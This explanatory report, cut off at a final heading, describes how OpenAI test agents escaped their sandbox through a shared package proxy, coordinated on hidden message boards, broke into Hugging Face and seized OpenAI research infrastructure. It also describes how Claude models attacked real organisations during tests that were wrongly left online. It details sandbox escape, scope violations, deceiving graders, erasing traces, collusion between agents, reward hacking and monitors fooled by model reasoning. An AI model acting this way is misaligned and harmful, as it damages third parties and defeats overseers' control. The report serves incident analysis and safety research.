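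There was little evidence that any of the models had aims of their own. After a long investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that Mythos Preview had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the published examples fit it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should still worry about such a model. Besides asking how criminals might use the model, the institute says, they should ask how it will behave if it has a hard task, room to act alone and restrictions with gaps in them. This seems right, because a model can leak an exploit or shut down other people's work without a hostile motive.

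It was less clear how secure a sandbox had to be to contain a model. o1 had used a service that OpenAI left open, and ROME's sandbox may have allowed outgoing connections. Mythos Preview developed an exploit, but outside testers of an early version found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with current patches. An operator could therefore still argue in April 2026 that configuring sandboxes carefully and installing patches promptly would contain the best models. None of the three cases included a break-in at another organisation.

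## How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet, broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's public service and spent a weekend inside them. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the fullest sequence of events, with times in UTC. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July.

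### The environment OpenAI designed

OpenAI used a separate container for each run of a training or testing task. Inside the container, the agent had a command line and programming tools, while network controls outside it limited what the agent could reach. OpenAI meant some tasks to run without internet access and gave others limited access to web pages through an internal service called WebCache.

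Agents installed software through a package proxy, which was OpenAI's own installation of a commercial product called JFrog Artifactory. Agents on many tasks logged in to it with the same credentials. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore save files on the same server.

OpenAI (2026) called this setup "highly isolated" in its first statement, on 21 July. That describes the containers better than the whole system, because every container that could install packages could also send requests to a program with an internet connection.

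The test that led to the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must develop a working attack on a vulnerable program. OpenAI had switched off its usual safety filters, as is common in such tests. ExploitGym's maintainers did not help run OpenAI's test environment, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers with full safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

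### Notes in the package proxy, May and June

The first signs of trouble appeared in training runs. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to make the proxy fetch the files through server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets someone make a server send requests for them. The attempt failed, but the agent saved a file on the proxy in the process.

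Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It guessed that an agent in a different container might have the file and left a note on the proxy asking for it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and the proxy became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents didn't have to exploit a flaw to set it up, because the shared credentials already let them write files. The message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and cutting the containers off from the internet did not prevent it.

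On 26 May, agents got the proxy to contact outside addresses for them, partly by using information from the message board. OpenAI treats this as their first internet access through the proxy, but in its timeline it also lists the first request to an arbitrary address under 4 June, without explaining the difference. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

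Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research went online through WebCache and found six publicly accessible Hugging Face user credentials. They used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and to set up a relay there for their own web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with its agents' break-in to Hugging Face's servers six weeks later, in July.

OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new model had access to the same proxy and could read what earlier models had written. OpenAI confirms that it trained the research model behind the break-in while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

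### The June compromise and the restart

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a zero-day vulnerability in how the proxy renewed login credentials and used it to upgrade their limited shared access to administrator access. They created administrator accounts for themselves and, over the following days, installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the proxy.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using the proxy as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation, and OpenAI does not say why.

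The agents therefore had another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the proxy caused an outage. While investigating it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and the agents' add-ons, which together pointed to an administrator-level takeover. They took the proxy offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the proxy. OpenAI also stopped giving new tasks the shared credentials, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

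The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or how much it mattered, although one team had seen agents using it in late May and responders had identified it on 27 June. The repairs therefore fixed a compromised server but kept the connections that had made it so useful. Agents in separate containers could still reach the same program, and that program could still reach the internet.

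### From the proxy to Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public bug-tracking website using another flaw that OpenAI had not known about. At first they could load web pages but not send data or fill in forms, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers who pieced together files the agents had left in public. The agents got around this limit by combining ordinary web services in ways the services' developers had not intended.

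That afternoon the agents started a new message board, this time writing their messages as folder names on the proxy. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used a message board between 7 and 13 July, each from its own sandbox. *Swarm traces* puts the number of agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face at 700.

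On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it even though it had taken over the machine, so it got out through the proxy, an exception that OpenAI had made for installing software.

The agents also took control of an application outside OpenAI and used it to launch later attacks. The application belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It ran CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and did not require users to log in. Modal said that the agents had not breached its own platform or the isolation between its customers. The agents also found leaked login details in a public archive for an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and used the account to store tools and stolen data.

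By then, agents in several runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed uploads, and posted them on the message board.

The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers read a certain kind of file. At 04:38 a server that processed the dataset returned some of its private settings, including credentials for the production systems. The agents then found a template injection, a type of flaw in which software runs text from an outsider as code. At 16:07 they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. One agent built a tool for controlling many servers at once, and in less than 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator or host-level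 access across several clusters.

### What the agents reached

By the end of 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and had taken full control of at least one underlying machine. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services.

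According to OpenAI's summary, the agents also had administrator-equivalent access to one Kubernetes cluster and had created a privileged container in another. OpenAI's detailed account describes the access to the first cluster more narrowly, as read-only access to its inventory. But early on 12 July the agents created new containers in two other connected clusters, which OpenAI regards as proof that they could modify Hugging Face's infrastructure.

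They also came close to altering Hugging Face's software. On 13 July agents modified a private code repository, submitted a draft change and triggered the automated checks on new code. The change never reached a release. Hugging Face had already reported that its published packages were clean and that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

One agent downloaded a private CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it to a public Hugging Face dataset. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI did not report that the rows were encrypted. Another GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a production server, but Hugging Face's access rules blocked its attempts to read more of the cluster.

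The clean-up missed some of what the agents had left behind. In September, Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data, including Hugging Face access keys, from a public link-shortening service where they had been available for over two months. Hugging Face said it had revoked the keys in July and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this collection.

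### The attack on OpenAI's own systems

Agents were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure at the same time. On 9 July one of them used another zero-day to replace a trusted container image in the proxy's store with its own version, so that the target in its assigned task would run it. The replacement worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the altered image. On 13 July agents used another zero-day to run code on the proxy and steal the key it used to sign login credentials, which let them make themselves administrators at any time.

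The most serious incidents occurred on 19 July. Agents broke out of one of the proxy's containers and took control of the host machine through a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel. In a separate run, agents based on a different unreleased model found the stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used it to gain administrator access again.

The agents then gained full control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's research virtual machines. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and opened connections that may have exposed part of the internal environment to the internet. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products, but the takeover was in one respect a worse containment failure than the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents controlled some of the infrastructure meant to confine them.

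### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when a language model it uses to sort through security signals flagged the intrusion. The company then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions with an AI model running on its own computers, because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data. The repairs Hugging Face listed include a change to its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower than it wanted.

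When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it could tell that AI agents were responsible but not which model powered them or who had sent them. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's alert at 12:03 on 19 July flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the proxy. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of that day's damage happened in between. Agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, took over the host machine at 15:59 and created another administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, one agent solved a challenge that the evaluation had set.

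The connection emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's proxy and the same outside storage account during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, though its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

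OpenAI first wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own network, but the company's later report shows that the activity behind the 19 July alert was not part of the events that led to Hugging Face. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert, and OpenAI has described no alert that identified it while it was happening. Some agents also tried to remove traces of their work or deceive the automated graders.

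### Where the two accounts differ

Hugging Face published two accounts of the attack in July, and they describe the entry point differently. The first, on 16 July, described two flaws that each let the attacker run code. The fuller account, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes one flaw that exposed files and another that let the attacker run code. OpenAI's report matches the later account but puts more emphasis on an earlier step involving 14 exposed user credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed. That seems fair, since Hugging Face published its first notice within days of the attack.

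OpenAI calls the flaws zero-days, while Hugging Face calls them familiar weaknesses and thinks a capable human attacker could have found them. Both descriptions can be right, since a zero-day isn't necessarily hard to find. Hugging Face attributes the agents' success more to the number of routes they tried, a few of which eventually worked.

OpenAI revised its account of how the agents reached the internet. On 21 July it said they had exploited the proxy and then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. A week later it said they had reached the internet through the proxy flaw itself, and the August report describes how the proxy relayed their requests.

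The published durations are closer than they appear. Hugging Face first described movement through its systems "over a weekend", and later roughly two and a half days inside them. The actions it recovered span four and a half days, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but that period includes preparation on the Modal customer's system, where Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July. About 58 hours passed between the first leak from a Hugging Face server in OpenAI's list and the last action in Hugging Face's logs, which is consistent with two and a half days.

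Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 actions, the most widely quoted number in the case. More than a quarter of these were preparation: 4,914 took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face's log starts six hours before the first code execution that OpenAI records on the Modal customer's system. Hugging Face also recovered submissions to the test running on that system, which may explain the gap.

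The two companies' accounts of the harm to customers are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions in five datasets, and the only customer records they read were operational data about searches. OpenAI reports that agents read or copied rows from private datasets, including ten protected rows from one used to evaluate models, but doesn't say whether those datasets were among the five. Hugging Face's assurance also covers only customers. Its own losses included source code and credentials, and Swarm traces found that agents had searched its internal Slack messages for information about their test.

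### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research containers off from the package proxy, which it later removed from that environment. It required every task there to run in a microVM and initially denied all outbound access. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down every task using models from the research model's family and locked away their weights, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

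JFrog fixed the proxy software for its other customers. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for one update credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that any single part of the environment may fail. It runs risky code in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised task or service from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still contact, and using its models to search for weaknesses in the environment.

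The most important change is a ban on "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk tasks, so they may not reach the internet through another program either. This is close to Lampson's rule of transitivity. The ban exempts a service that supplies cached web content to tasks that need it. Agents had used WebCache to write to Hugging Face in May, so the new design's effectiveness depends on how tightly OpenAI restricts this service.

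OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It had monitored many training runs this way, but not the evaluations in which the break-in occurred. It now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools that involves models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

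According to OpenAI, this monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it knew about this incident to improve the monitor, so catching the same behaviour again is an easier test than catching something new. In August the company was still developing tools to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answered an alert.

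## Why OpenAI's agents left their test environment

OpenAI's agents left their test environment while trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass in the intended way. Most of the evidence about why they left comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. For one, OpenAI reviewed its own records, including records of the models' training. For the other, three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risks, examined the written reasoning of agents that had used the message board. Both reports describe unsolvable tasks as a major cause, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

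### ExploitGym and its unsolvable tasks

The test used a benchmark from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a paper by university researchers with partners at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The benchmark has 898 tasks based on flaws that once existed in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to build an attack that runs code on a separate target system, and retrieve a flag there to prove the attack worked. A second AI model then reads the transcript to check that the agent used the assigned flaw instead of an easier one.

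Triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it, and some flaws can only crash the program, not run code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are impossible, but they have no complete set of solutions to show which ones. They later estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks can be solved, according to the blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. That would leave roughly 270 to 360 that cannot.

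In OpenAI's own evaluations, no model has correctly answered 198 of the tasks (22%). This is fewer than the benchmark's makers would expect, perhaps because OpenAI didn't check which flaw the agent had used. An agent could then get credit for an "impossible" task by using a different flaw. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard.

These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Part of the gap may exist because agents stop once they solve their task, while stuck agents keep looking around. But the agents' reasoning also suggests that being stuck led them to seek help. The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that the flaw in its task was useless, because the program discarded the data the flaw affected, and its first message asked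 for ideas. Tasks about old software flaws also gave agents a reason to explore the package proxy, where they might find other versions of the target program.

The ExploitGym paper, published two months before the incident, showed that agents did not always use the flaw they were assigned. GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120 of them, and Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226 but used it for 157. When agents used a different flaw, it was usually because they had noticed a more useful one nearby. In rarer cases, they concluded that the assigned flaw could not work and looked for something else to attack.

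Not every agent looks for a way around an impossible task. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, facing the same obstacle, often judged a flaw unexploitable and ended the run early.

### Persistence and long runs

OpenAI's models, including the research model it had trained for persistence, rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Many of their runs lasted for days, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped most runs in the original study after two hours. Some of OpenAI's runs also had reasoning budgets well beyond those in its products.

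Agents were more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A longer run gave an agent more chances to probe its sandbox and come across the board. This is a reason to distrust short safety tests, because a model that stays inside its sandbox for two hours may leave it over several days.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Only about 1,200 used the board between 7 and 13 July, but those that did could use one another's discoveries.

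OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination may be rare across the industry, but its recurrence at OpenAI is hard to reconcile with calling the incident an outlier. According to the company's own timeline, agents built a message board in May and took over the package proxy in June, and a new board appeared within two days of the restart on 7 July.

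### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send test inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy and submitted an exact duplicate. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set one. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a reward, which made the model more likely to do this again.

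This kind of probing was especially common when a tool or internet connection that the agent expected was missing or broken. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning and found that the probing became more frequent over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. Overall cheating also rose in the runs behind the incident, though the models mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

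The rise fits OpenAI's explanation that rewards reinforced the probing, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the rewards caused. Models also become more capable during training, so they get better at finding openings. A comparison run without the rewards would help separate the two effects, but OpenAI didn't report one.

Training may also explain the message board. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents through an official communication tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over one training run, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the agents carried the habit over from training with the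 official tool. The research model also had direct practice with a message board, because the first one was in use during its training.

OpenAI says it cannot guarantee that every training task is solvable, because faults in its systems and the number of tasks make some errors hard to avoid. It therefore plans to discourage such behaviour through the reward, train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, and set thresholds for intervening in a training run.

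### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board that held more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI selected the roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that matched a simple search for the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in their collection, so their evidence about the board that week is close to complete.

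OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore left out the first messages in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the training causes.

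Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so the investigators couldn't run it to test how it behaved under different conditions. And because OpenAI had supplied only transcripts that its searches linked to the board or the attack, the investigators couldn't compare the agents in them with the far larger number that never took part.

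OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It cut details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment, but acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions.

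The investigation's biggest weakness was its reliance on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious code change an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

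This matters more for the findings that depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications, which include the count of about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face and most of the findings about motive. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board comes from a text search.

### What the agents knew

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their scope. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that the attack went beyond the task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. But they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they can't say what proportion of the 700 agents understood that the attack was out of scope.

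The agents had already been told to use only the assigned flaw and warned that other methods would fail, so clearer rules alone probably would not have prevented the attack.

Ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part after deciding that the activity was malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

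Agents on the board strongly influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that were active there before the attack and had used the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. Some treated requests from other agents almost as orders. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents.

Reward hacking alone doesn't explain that last behaviour, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. A habit of cooperation learned in training could plausibly explain it, and an OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to the investigators. But several of the volunteers already believed they would fail, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

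### Were the agents looking for answers?

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to "cheat by finding the solutions online" instead of doing the task. But Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra conclude that most of the agents were more interested in how the automated grader worked than in the solutions.

Their explanation begins on the message board, where, according to Greenblatt's summary, the agents had found within four hours a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a second model would check their transcripts, as the paper describes. They did not know that OpenAI had left out this step. Agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and hoped to learn how the grading worked from records of other test runs on Hugging Face.

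The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol look for reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other test runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
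| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target system | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model classified around 60% as seeking the grader and roughly 30% as seeking solutions or transcripts. These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely and thought the two motives often overlapped. A transcript of an earlier run, for example, might contain both an answer and clues about the grading. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

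The figures still fit the investigators' account better than OpenAI's for the agents that joined at the peak. Many of those agents were confident that their tasks had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one. OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier stages better, when agents began asking for test material on Hugging Face and inferred that the site might host solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

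What testers should do depends on why agents leave. If agents leave only to find answers, keeping the answers off the internet removes much of their reason to leave. That won't deter an agent that has concluded no answer exists. For those cases, testers could remove tasks that nobody can show to be solvable, or give credit to an agent that reports a good reason why its task is impossible.

### OpenAI's test of propensity

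After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when OpenAI replaced the short, general instructions it normally gives research models with the setup of its public products.

OpenAI describes this result separately for ChatGPT's setup and for the setup of Codex, its coding product. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

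The test is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its setup, and that the rate to expect from OpenAI's products can't be inferred from the July attack. It can't show which part of the setup made the difference, because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together. It also doesn't show that the remaining risk is small, because OpenAI did not publish the original rate or the number of runs, or say whether the test included a message board or runs lasting several days. OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" this far, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

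Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough at this scale. It would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. This is only an illustration, because the agents encouraged one another and a much smaller group might never have organised an attack.

OpenAI's products also have other safeguards. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. Separately, when Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, every exploit attempt failed, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools.

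But a filter can easily detect an ExploitGym task, because the task is an open request to attack software. The agent that tried to break through the package proxy on 8 May had been asked to complete a spreadsheet, so a filter would have found no such request in its task.

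## Evaluations left connected to the internet by mistake at Anthropic and other companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises that it had believed were offline. OpenAI and Meta then disclosed intrusions from the same supplier's test environment.

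### How the tests came to be online

The supplier was Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for leading AI developers. Anthropic stated in its prompts that Claude had no internet access, but machines in Irregular's environment did. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until July. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, so a model that came across a real website had no list of permitted targets to check it against.

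Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how models in one exercise came to target a real company. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee take data from a company's production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company, but it matched a little-known website that they missed in their initial check. They gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and the models kept to those addresses in the vast majority of runs but targeted the real site in a handful.

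Irregular argues, as AISI does, that some tests need internet access to be realistic. This may be why the environment had a connection, though neither company has explained the misunderstanding in detail.

The stray attacks were hard to spot. According to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of such tests are full of attacks anyway. It also typically has only two or three days to run thousands of simulations. But these difficulties don't make an open connection hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

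### The four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents and seven evaluation runs. In each run, one Claude model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the simulated company for about 1,800 actions without success. Then it searched more widely and discovered a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. This was the most aggressive of four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the company. In July Anthropic considered it the incident with the most serious impact. The company's user list already contained entries such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects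 other AI agents had left.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this could have been the intended solution, but Mythos 5 had reached the real registry. The model spent most of the run trying to open an account there, and at one point tried to get money to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter that company's live database.

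The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its simulated target shut down automatically after 24 hours, in the middle of the task. The model searched for the target, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring systems were other players' targets and broke into one of them, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. When it recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

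The earliest incident took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried seven more times during the run. Meanwhile, it got onto the internet and into an outside party's machine, where it gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

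Three of these incidents began after the assigned task had stalled, much as OpenAI's agents looked for help when they could not solve their tasks. The exception was Mythos 5, which reached the internet within about 30 actions and settled on its plan soon afterwards. Giving models a working way to end stalled tasks may do a lot to prevent such incidents. In a later experiment, Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it found its target gone and offered it a way to end the task without penalty. The model quit within four steps every time.

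### The searches that found them

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and found three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

That review covered the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To publish quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. They included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

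Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

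Relying on Claude to read the transcripts is a weakness, because a model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed those statements and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The larger search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so it can detect at least some such cases, but its clean result is less reassuring than the number of transcripts suggests.

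### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic concluded in July that the failure was operational because, it argued, Claude had false information about its network and, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it had examined by then, stopped once it identified its target as real.

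By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", since its only basis was what Claude had written. It still regards the open connection as the immediate cause, but it now sees two forms of misalignment in the models' conduct. One is biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had reported milder examples of both in earlier system cards.

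The new interpretation relies largely on resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it has just seen, and count how often it behaves differently. If a model attacked only because it thought the target was fake, it should stop when shown evidence that the target is real.

#### Mythos 5

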